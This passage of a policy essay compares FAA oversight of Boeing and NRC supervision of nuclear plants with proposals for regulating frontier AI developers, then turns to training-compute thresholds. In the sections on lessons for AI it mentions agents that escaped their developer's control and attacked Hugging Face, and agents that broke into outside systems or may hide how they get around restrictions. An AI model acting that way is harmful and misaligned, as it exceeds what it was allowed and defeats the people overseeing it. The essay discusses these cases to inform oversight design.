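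Boeing's procedures required a removal record for this job. The record would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for an inspection afterwards, but nobody created one. On 19 September 2023 someone closed the plug during a shift when the door team, the only workers allowed to do so, was absent. There was no paperwork for the plug, so the next day an inspector checked the paperwork for the rivets and signed off the area. Insulation then covered the place where the bolts should have been.

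Alaska Airlines received the aircraft about three months before the accident. Over many flights the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch, too little for a pilot to notice on a routine walk around the aircraft. The plug came off on 5 January 2024, about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries and the crew landed safely.

The FAA itself must have issued this aircraft's airworthiness certificate, because Boeing lost the power to issue them for the MAX in 2019 and did not regain any of it until 2025. The FAA's final check of the finished aircraft did not reveal that four bolts were missing behind an insulation blanket. Without the missing record, the inspectors had no way of knowing they should look there.

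The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and described more cases where workers didn't need to record a removal than cases where they did. Nobody on the door team that day had ever opened a plug, and the colleague who usually did it was on leave. Since 2022, Boeing had also hired many people with no manufacturing experience to bring production back up, without assessing how this might affect quality.

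Boeing and the FAA already knew about all of this. Boeing had substantially revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023 the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases. Boeing reported nine of them itself, and the FAA found the other seven. The FAA forgoes penalties when a company promptly reports a violation and fixes it, and the nine reports suggest that this incentive works. The FAA accepted Boeing's remedy each time, but workers kept removing parts without recording the removals.

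The FAA had five inspectors on the 737 program. In the year to September 2023, inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned the instruction on removing parts. The inspectors knew about the instruction's history, but the agency's planning tools did not carry that knowledge into the next year's audits, and the agency normally kept enforcement records for only five years. Its risk tool rated Renton as high risk, but the factory's size and complexity alone guaranteed that rating. The inspectors whom the NTSB interviewed did not know how the tool selected what they should examine. The NTSB named the FAA's surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause.

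Boeing's safety management system did not catch the problem either. Boeing had set it up under a 2015 settlement with the FAA and had been running it since June 2021. The FAA accepted the system because the necessary procedures existed, but did not inspect how it worked because no regulation yet required Boeing to have such a system. Boeing used it to start a risk assessment of the parts-removal instruction in June 2023 and had not finished when the aircraft left the factory. None of the production workers the NTSB later interviewed could say what a safety management system was.

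### The audit and the production limit

After grounding the 737-9, the FAA told Boeing on 24 January 2024 that it would not allow any expansion of MAX production (FAA, 2024). It also put more inspectors in Renton and Wichita and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit. Publicly, the agency said only that it had found violations in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit 7 of 13, figures repeated in Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, said the problems went beyond paperwork to how workers managed their tools and the order in which they did jobs.

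Boeing had 90 days to write a plan for fixing its production, and the FAA gave detailed input throughout. The plan had to simplify work instructions, strengthen training and supplier oversight, increase internal audits and explain how Boeing would know whether its changes worked. FAA leaders then met with the company weekly.

Boeing and the FAA also refined six measures of the health of the production line. These include the share of employees who are proficient, hours of rework per aircraft, shortages of parts from suppliers, and the number of jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves final assembly. Bad readings trigger a risk assessment. Boeing had tracked such figures for years, but focused more on output than on risk. It also changed its rules so that an aircraft stays where it is on the line until workers have finished certain jobs, unless managers assess the risk of moving it and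 plan for that risk.

The production limit of 38 aircraft a month made little difference at first, because Boeing's output in 2024 was well below that (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. In May 2026 Boeing completed what it called a "capstone review" with the agency for 47 a month, after first testing its system at that rate, according to AviationPros. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, was "highly confident" of success. But by 27 October he was saying that Boeing needed longer than expected to show it could perform at 47, so completing the review evidently did not mean that Boeing could keep up the rate. The company now aims to stabilize at 47 in 2027 and go to 52 in the second half of that year, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026).

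It is hard to say how much the limit itself improved quality. Ortberg reported a 40 percent improvement in rework in final assembly since the start of 2025, but that is the company's own figure, and Boeing also had more inspectors in its factories, new training and new procedures over that period. The more convincing evidence comes from how the FAA handed back the power to issue airworthiness certificates. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took alternate weeks issuing them for some MAX and 787 aircraft. Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable production quality whichever one issued the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing them for all of these aircraft. The FAA kept its power to inspect, and it says its inspectors will spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, where they can do more good.

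### What AI regulators could borrow

Release approval for AI works like the two aviation certificates that apply to products. The door plug shows that even competent inspectors with a physical product in front of them can learn little about how it was made by examining it. A developer's testing, isolation and monitoring therefore need separate approval, with a right of inspection that lasts as long as the company trains frontier models.

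Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use aviation as one of their examples for AI regulation. They describe both the type certificate and the production certificate, and cite earlier work by Cole Salvador on how FAA certification could map to frontier AI. The approvals they have in mind would cover training a model, releasing its weights, and giving outside software access to it. These are sensible points at which to ask for evidence, but each is a single decision. The production certificate also requires the manufacturer to follow an approved procedure continuously, and frontier AI needs this part of aviation law most.

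AI regulators could not copy the production certificate exactly. An aircraft factory has to make the thousandth aircraft match the first, but an AI developer can copy a model's weights perfectly and almost for free, so the copies have no manufacturing defects. Developers can make mistakes each time they make a new model or change an old one, and aviation would count that work as design. A closer precedent is the EU aviation safety agency's approval of design organizations as well as designs. A company normally has to show that its staff, procedures and internal checks are adequate before it can get a type certificate for a large aircraft.

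Developers will inevitably do some of the checking themselves. The FAA had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers to manage Boeing's certificates when the door-plug aircraft was in production, and an AI regulator would probably have even more trouble hiring people who understand the newest systems. The MAX suggests that a regulator should not delegate the checking of anything new, or of anything whose function has grown since it was last assessed. For example, a developer might tell officials in March that a monitoring tool only flags suspicious behavior by agents. If the tool can also restart agents by June, the developer needs to tell officials, and someone outside the company should reassess the whole system.

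The alternating weeks are worth copying for routine checks. A regulator could test half of a developer's minor updates, let the company test the rest, and compare the results. Similar results would show that the company checks about as well as the regulator, though both could still be missing the same problems. The FAA, for example, was issuing every MAX certificate itself when it approved the aircraft that later lost a door plug.

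Employees who check their own company's work also need protection. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported on the Boeing unit that acts for the FAA. It found a gap between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and some interviewees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Many AI developers also use their own models to check work, as Anthropic did when it measured how much of its research Claude led. A model used this way may share the blind spots of the systems it is judging.

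Of the FAA's tools, the production limit may be the most useful model for regulating AI. The agency could have revoked Boeing's production certificate, but that would have shut down one of the world's two large makers of airliners, and nobody at Boeing can have thought it likely. A limit on growth was a milder threat and so more believable, and it gave the company a reason to fix its production without putting it out of business. For a frontier developer, a comparable measure might be a limit on the compute it uses for AI research, which would rise as the company showed that it could isolate its agents and respond to warnings. Freezing growth would hurt an AI company sooner than it hurt Boeing, because AI companies expect to grow much faster.

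Such a limit works only if the regulator is willing to keep it in place. In May 2026 FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said he was "absolutely comfortable" with Boeing's move from 42 to 47 aircraft a month and that the company's success was important for the country (Miami Herald, 2026). He may have been right on both counts, but an agency that wants a company to grow should publish the quality figures it relies on, so that outsiders can see whether the company earned the increase. AI regulators would face more of this pressure, since governments tend to see their leading developers as national assets. These regulators would also need clear legal powers. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law to allow this kind of regulation, and that regulators should spell out what a developer is entitled to do and from when. A company that didn't know what it was entitled to could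 hardly contest a limit, and a court might well agree that this was unfair.

Boeing's experience with its SMS is also a warning about laws like SB 53. The FAA accepted a system with all the right procedures, but the people building the aircraft had never heard of it. An auditor at an AI company should talk to the engineers who run training jobs at night before reading the safety framework. The auditor should also ask which people or AI systems now do the work. Boeing never assessed the risk of relying on inexperienced workers, and AI developers have changed their workforce much faster than Boeing did, by handing most of their coding to AI systems.

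### Where the comparison fails

Engineers understand the physics of aircraft well enough to calculate the load at which a wing will break, and they can then bend a real wing until it breaks. Nobody can work out from a model's weights what an agent will do when it meets an obstacle in a test environment. Aircraft inspectors can also compare the product with a drawing, so any competent mechanic can tell whether four bolts are there, but there is no drawing of what a trained model should look like inside.

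Aircraft also stay in service long enough to build up a record. The 737 had been flying for half a century when the MAX appeared, and regulators trusted the MAX too much, partly because of that history. A frontier AI model may be in use for only a few months before its developer replaces it.

Corrections in aviation can also take years. After the accident, Boeing and Spirit designed two extra devices to hold the door plug in place, and added cords so that loose bolts would hang where workers could see them. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting them to new aircraft in 2026. The FAA's program to improve its oversight of Boeing, which followed a critical audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, has target dates that run to March 2028. These schedules are reasonable for aircraft, but if an AI regulator took two years to correct its audit methods, the models it had been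 auditing would no longer be in use.

Aviation safety also improved partly through crashes. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and they argue that waiting for a disaster may be too late if AI systems escape human control. A plane crash ends, and investigators can usually find its cause before many more people die. Even this process can be too slow, as when a second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

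AI is easier to fix than aircraft in one respect. A developer that runs its models on its own servers can change or withdraw every copy within hours, while airlines took more than three weeks to inspect the grounded 737-9s. But the fault has to be identified first. The FAA could write its emergency directive in a day because the missing plug had left an obvious hole in the side of the aircraft. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators first had to work out what the agents had done.

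## Nuclear power: supervising an operator for the life of the plant

A nuclear operator runs one plant for decades and keeps altering it, which is closer to what a frontier developer does with its training and testing systems than repeatedly building the same aircraft is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor and then supervises it until it closes, using written operating limits, a rule on changes, inspectors who work at the plant, and ratings that determine how closely the NRC inspects it. The system has a long record, including one very serious problem it failed to catch, and many people blame it for the shortage of new reactors.

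### The licence and its limits

An operating licence initially lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can currently renew it for 20 years at a time. Most American reactors have already passed 40 years. A plant that reaches the original limit isn't necessarily worn out, because the limit was set for antitrust and financial reasons, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains.

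Two documents govern daily operation. The final safety analysis report describes the plant, its procedures, and the calculations showing that it could cope with the accidents its designers considered. It serves much the same purpose as a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. The technical specifications, which are part of the licence, set limits on operation and state what operators must do if the plant exceeds them. For example, leaks of unknown origin from the reactor's cooling system are typically limited to one gallon a minute. If a leak is larger, operators must reduce it within a few hours or shut the reactor down. Because the limit is set in advance, nobody has to argue about whether the leak is serious enough to justify losing a day's electricity sales.

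### Changing the plant without approval

Operators constantly replace parts, rewrite procedures and update calculations. A federal rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 lets them do this without asking the NRC, as long as the change doesn't require new technical specifications and doesn't meet any of eight criteria. The criteria in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* fall into five groups. An operator needs an amendment to its licence before making a change that would:

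- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the safety report already covers;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
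- depart from the methods of calculation that the report used to show that the plant is safe.

The NRC added the word "minimal" in a revision, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). The older wording required operators to get approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident at all, which included many trivial changes.

A comment on draft NRC guidance suggests an example of a change that passes. An operator moves a safety calculation from a mainframe to a workstation and runs the same cases on both machines. The results always agree within 1 percent, which is less than the calculation's margin of error. The plant itself hasn't changed, so no accident has become more likely. Only the criterion on methods could apply, and the rule makes an exception when the results are "essentially the same". The operator keeps a written record of this reasoning and summarizes the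 change in its next report to the NRC, due at least every 24 months.

One change that would fail is replacing the separate analog controls of two backup pumps with identical software. A single bug could then stop both pumps at once. If the safety report only considered losing one pump, this would be a malfunction with a different result, and the operator would have to apply for an amendment even if each new controller were more reliable than the old one.

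The rule does not entirely solve the problem of small steps. Once an operator has made a change, it counts as part of the safety report, so the operator compares the next change with the plant as already altered. A long series of minimal increases could add up. The technical specifications and the design limits on the barriers guard against this because they do not change with the report. An operator cannot cross these limits without the NRC's agreement, however many small changes it has made.

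### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC's predecessor tried placing inspectors at plants in a pilot program that began in 1974. The NRC had 20 of these resident inspectors in 1978 and had them at every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Under its staffing policy, the NRC normally assigns two to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. In December 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

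Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. They sometimes come at night or on weekends. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly, and when something goes wrong, the inspectors make the agency's first assessment. Federal rules give them the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees once they have identified themselves and passed the normal access controls. The rules also forbid plant staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming.

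People tend to make friends where they work for years, so to protect residents' objectivity, the NRC limits them to seven years at any one plant, discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, and makes them disclose existing relationships with staff or contractors. Residents also inspect other sites. The seven-year limit means that an inspector who knows a plant well has to leave it and a newcomer has to learn it. A staff paper, NRC (1997), weighed that trade-off at a time when residents had become less experienced on average and their rate of leaving the program had risen for four years in a row.

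### From a finding to a response

Until 2000, the NRC graded plants under a system that people regarded as inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. The Reactor Oversight Process replaced it. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, by the NRC's executive director for operations (King, 2026), lists the seven areas the process covers, which the agency calls cornerstones: preventing events that could lead to an accident, the safety systems that respond to such events, the barriers that hold in radiation, emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and security.

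The NRC gets information on each area from two sources. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. That indicator changes from Green to White when a reactor has more than three such shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Inspectors also follow a baseline program at every plant and record any failures as findings. The NRC rates each finding by how much it adds to risk. For many findings about reactor equipment, the measure is the added yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, which analysts calculate with a model of how the plant's systems could fail.

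| Color | Added chance of core damage per year | Usual response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator fixes the fault and baseline inspections continue |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check whether the operator has understood and dealt with the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection also looks for the same weakness elsewhere |
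| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A large team examines how the whole plant is run |

Suppose a backup generator was broken for a month before anyone noticed. In the plant's model, the yearly chance of core damage is 2 in 100,000 with the generator and 12 in 100,000 without it. The difference is 10 in 100,000, but the fault lasted a twelfth of a year, so it added about 0.8 in 100,000, which makes the finding White. Several White findings together can bring the same stronger response as a Yellow one. The NRC can order a shutdown if it loses confidence that the operator can run the plant safely.

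Reactor safety has improved under this system. Over 25 years, the number of events that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage fell by about 60 percent. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged roughly half their rate in the first five years. Findings above Green have been about 70 percent rarer since 2015 than before, though some of that drop came from new security thresholds. Green findings are a much worse measure of safety. King writes that the NRC's regions disagreed on which problems were too minor to record, and the number of Green findings fell partly because the agency gave inspectors new guidance. Operators also improved their equipment and maintenance during this period, so nobody can say how much of the progress came from supervision.

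### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

Congress created the NRC to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. *Regulating the NRC* (Schaefer, 2002) recounts that critics had attacked the Atomic Energy Commission for trying to do both. The NRC opened in 1975, and four years later part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

A relief valve at Three Mile Island had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Operators at Davis-Besse in Ohio had made much the same mistake in 1977, but their reactor was at low power and they noticed in time. No clear warning from that event reached the operators on shift at Three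 Mile Island.

The industry responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports of mishaps and inspects its members' plants with teams that include staff from other plants. It grades each plant and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but not with the public. An insurer owned by the utilities takes the grades into account, so a bad grade costs a utility money. INPO could be frank partly because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all the utilities, and because most of them did not compete for customers.

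Government inspectors are still needed alongside INPO. An NRC employee told CNN that federal inspectors had found problems that the plants had missed, some of them significant. Davis-Besse was in trouble again even after the industry's system for learning from mishaps had been running for more than twenty years.

### Davis-Besse: corrosion with inspectors on site

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid, and had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water, and it had not been designed to do so. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed,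 the core would probably have melted.

The corrosion had likely been going on for several years, and resident inspectors were at the plant throughout. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by GAO, Congress's audit office, the inspectors knew about boric acid on the vessel lid and about air monitors clogged with it. They did not realize what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have known. NRC officials told GAO that even if the inspectors had reported the signs fully, the agency would have acted only if it considered them a significant safety concern.

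The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the plant for not giving safety problems enough attention. It also found that the NRC, the plant and the wider industry had failed to follow up on what they already knew, and that the NRC had not brought its information together when it assessed the plant. In 1993 the industry had argued that routine inspections would reveal any corrosion of the lid long before it became dangerous. The NRC accepted this without checking whether plants carried out those inspections properly. Tests had since shown that leaking acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew of the results. The technical specifications set a clear and enforceable limit on leaks, but it was much too high for this danger, because a leak could do this damage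 while far below the limit and too small for the plant's instruments to measure.

While the lid was corroding, the NRC consistently rated FirstEnergy, the operator, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

The NRC nearly found the damage earlier. After another plant discovered badly cracked nozzles in 2001, the agency asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refueling stop planned for the end of March. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant down, but the two sides agreed that it could run until mid-February. GAO found that the agency had no guidance for deciding on a shutdown, so it used its guidance for licence amendments and did not always follow it. The NRC's risk estimate was too low and still exceeded the level it generally accepted. FirstEnergy's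 nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

Davis-Besse stayed closed until March 2004. Senior NRC managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, and the agency required more thorough examinations of reactor vessels and trained its inspectors better. In a letter, NRC (2004), it complained that GAO's draft was not balanced, and it rejected the recommendation to write specific guidance on shutdowns. GAO was right to insist on that guidance, because without an agreed standard the NRC ended up negotiating the closing date with a company that would lose money each day the plant stood idle.

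### The argument that nuclear regulation went too far

Many critics draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power, arguing that regulators made it so slow and expensive that the country largely stopped building reactors. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites the American Action Forum, a think tank, which counted only two plants approved since 1989 under the earlier licensing framework. Delay can also kill people, because coal plants that run in place of reactors pollute the air. A regulator that takes the blame for accidents but not for unbuilt plants will tend to be too cautious.

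The NRC now accepts part of this criticism. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. The NRC had certified their design in such detail that the builders needed approval for many departures from it, and the agency says some of those requests "may not have been important to safety". The rule on changes can also discourage better engineering. An operator that wants to replace an old calculation method with a more accurate one may need a licence amendment simply because the safety report describes the old one. Most of the rule on what a construction application must contain has not changed since 1968.

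Still, regulation cannot be the whole explanation. The count of two leaves out reactors that the NRC licensed but nobody built, including those at Turkey Point in Florida and Fermi in Michigan. Natural gas was cheap, and new reactors looked like a bad investment. At Vogtle, construction began before engineers had finished the detailed design, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

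Most of the evidence of excessive cost also concerns approval before and during construction. Inspecting a running plant costs little by comparison. The baseline inspection program took 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, about the working year of one full-time employee, although plant staff also spend time answering questions and preparing documents. American reactors ran at under 60 percent of capacity around 1980 and have run at around 90 percent since the early 2000s, so on-site inspectors evidently did not stop operators from getting much better at producing electricity.

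### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. Executive Order 14300 set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals, and enforced them by restricting the fees the agency can collect, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, had already required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient.

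On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. Together with earlier cuts and proposed changes to security inspections, it reduces baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, and the seven cornerstones remain. Inspectors will record fewer minor findings and do some of their work remotely, and regional offices will send fewer or smaller teams. At least one staff member formally objected to the change in how inspectors screen minor findings, but the NRC has not published the objection.

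The agency reasons that better performance justifies less inspection. Its figures on shutdowns and near misses are good evidence about the fleet as a whole, but not about a fault that nobody has noticed. Davis-Besse also had a good rating, which was one reason the NRC looked less closely. The cut in regional visits is more worrying, because the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the acid but needed a specialist to tell them what it meant. Better training since then may partly make up for the lost visits.

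A proposed rule from July 2026 would change 10 CFR 50.59 itself. Operators could use risk models to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. They could also adopt some new calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their program for checking such methods. The agency would then review how a company tests its models rather than each model. This move toward process regulation should help with the problem of outdated methods. But relying on a risk model is less safe when it leaves out the fault that matters, as the Davis-Besse estimate showed. NRC officials say the whole package, which covers much more than this rule, could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). As of July, the final version was planned for 29 December, according to a timeline from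 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

Other reforms reduce independent checks. The NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and will instead watch operators run their own, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported. A rule published in November would confine the NRC's independent committee of safety experts to legally required reviews and "novel or noteworthy" issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The agency is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "very senior, most experienced folks" had left and that interns and fellows would replace them, as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. It will take years to learn whether any of these changes makes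 reactors less safe, because serious faults are rare and can stay hidden for a long time.

### What carries over to AI

Technical specifications are probably the easiest part to copy. A developer and its regulator could agree in advance that agents stop running whenever the system that logs their actions fails, or that a test ends if a model reaches the internet without permission. The limit and the response would be written down before anyone was under pressure to keep going. At OpenAI, staff saw warning signs in May, but the agents kept running until they attacked Hugging Face in July.

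The rule on changes covers procedures as well as equipment, and also tests and experiments that the safety report does not describe. A similar scope would be useful for AI, because a rule that applied only to new models would not cover a decision to test an old model with weaker safeguards, which can be more dangerous than a new release. But an operator can only apply 10 CFR 50.59 because it has a long document describing the plant and the accidents analyzed. AI developers would first have to write something comparable, and they would have to report far more often than every 24 months.

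Resident inspectors are the obvious precedent for embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company. Davis-Besse suggests that access alone achieves little. The people on site need to be able to recognize warning signs and to have specialists elsewhere who will take an odd observation seriously.

AI companies could also use something like INPO. Several companies' agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and the companies could have learned from each other's near misses. They have a similar interest in preventing a disaster that would discredit them all. But unlike the utilities of 1979, they compete fiercely for customers and staff, and the details of a failed test may reveal how a company trains its models. A law would probably have to require companies to report near misses and protect their secrets. The split between promotion and safety is also worth copying,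 because the American office that tested Fable 5's safeguards belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business grow.

The greatest difficulty in applying this model to AI is that AI researchers have no list of the main ways a system can fail, and no failure rates to put into it. Nuclear engineers largely agree on how a reactor can fail. They can list the main ways it might lose its cooling water, estimate how often each pump and valve breaks, and combine these figures into a chance of core damage. This analysis is becoming more important in the United States, where it is central to the NRC's new licensing path for advanced reactors (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Without a similar analysis, an AI company asked whether a change creates "an accident of a different type" would have little to compare it with. If a regulator had tried to assign a color to the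 escape of OpenAI's agents, it could not have calculated how much the event increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Good indicators are scarce for the same reason. A reactor shutdown is easy to count, and everyone agrees that fewer is better. A regulator could count how often AI agents get around their restrictions, but a low number might mean that the agents behave well, that the company isn't looking, or that the agents have become better at hiding it. Even the NRC, with 25 years of data, set out in 2025 to write new indicators and gave up after concluding that the benefits would be smaller than it had hoped. An AI regulator could still record incidents and require companies to fix their causes. Color ratings would be premature, since they would depend mainly on the judgment of whoever assigned them. The NRC abandoned its earlier grading system in 2000 for that reason.

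## Which developers the rules should cover

The NRC knows whom it supervises because nobody may run a power reactor without its licence. Lawmakers who want to supervise frontier AI first have to choose a coverage trigger, a fact that brings a company or model under the law. They have mostly considered three: the compute that went into a model, what people use the model for, and the size or spending of the company that made it. The choice matters because a law's duties tend to concern whatever its trigger measures. A law that applies to models above a certain size will mostly regulate those models, and it may miss weaknesses elsewhere in the company.

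### Counting training compute

For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter takes about two operations to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula and a second method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they reach.

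Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware method gives about the same total for 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed for four weeks. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, where the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk, but well below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

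The developer then runs three rounds of reinforcement learning that use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. Total compute is 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the second round and 1.14 × 10²⁶ after the third, so the model passes California's threshold a little over halfway through the third round. The developer has not released anything yet.

All three main laws count these later rounds. California's compute total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The final version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same words. The EU also adds up training compute, and the European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's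 life.

The laws differ more on timing. In the EU, a developer should estimate the total compute before pretraining starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the model will exceed the threshold. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use enough compute to meet the law's threshold. If the company in the example planned all three rounds before training began, SB 53 would apply from the first day. If it decided on the third round only after seeing the results of the second, the law would apply much later, to a model that staff might already be using.

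The EU is lenient with companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the pretrained model in the example, the threshold would be 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using a compute threshold. Training compute is easy to calculate, and developers cannot easily evade a threshold because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. It is harder for outsiders to check a developer's exact figure. The EU accepts estimates within 30 percent, and the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses the difficulty of verifying declared and undeclared training runs.

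### Where compute thresholds fail

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill built around the 10²⁶ threshold. The same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use o1-mini to show what was wrong with the bill. The model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Research from Microsoft put it at about 100 billion parameters, a figure that may have been released by accident and may be wrong. If it is right, and OpenAI used the 15 trillion tokens typical of leading models at the time, pretraining took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size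 o1 in mathematics and coding.

These models also do better with more inference compute, which a training threshold leaves out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect training compute itself to become harder to define. When lawmakers first proposed thresholds, pretraining took roughly 99 percent of the total. By 2025, observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to rise. They ask several questions that a law would have to answer:

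- Should the total include compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by AI?
- If a developer tries a new training technique on a model and gains nothing, should that compute count?
- If models keep learning while customers use them, does all of that use become training?
- If a covered model designs a much more efficient architecture, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold, should the law cover the successor? What about the successor's own successors, or an architecture that people and AI designed together?

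The Commission's guidelines, published 11 days after the paper, clearly settle the first question by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. On the second question, the guidelines count compute that directly updates the model, but not compute used for failed experiments in generating data.

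The question about successors is still difficult. The guidelines exclude research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". In 2025 that was a sensible way to keep ordinary experiments out of the compute total. It is much less clear what to do when an AI system runs the experiments, draws the lesson and writes the new training code, because the exclusion no longer fits but counting all the compute behind every AI-written improvement would be unworkable.

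The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. This keeps the calculation manageable, but a small model can owe much of its ability to compute that isn't counted in its total.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and that 239 will have passed 10²⁶ by 2030. If that happens, officials will spend much of their time on models that are no longer near the frontier. Sexton would let the federal government adjust the threshold and designate models by capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous capabilities trigger the law, developers will have a reason not to look for them. This objection is strong when developers do all the testing, but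 weaker when the government can run its own tests.

### Rules that depend on use

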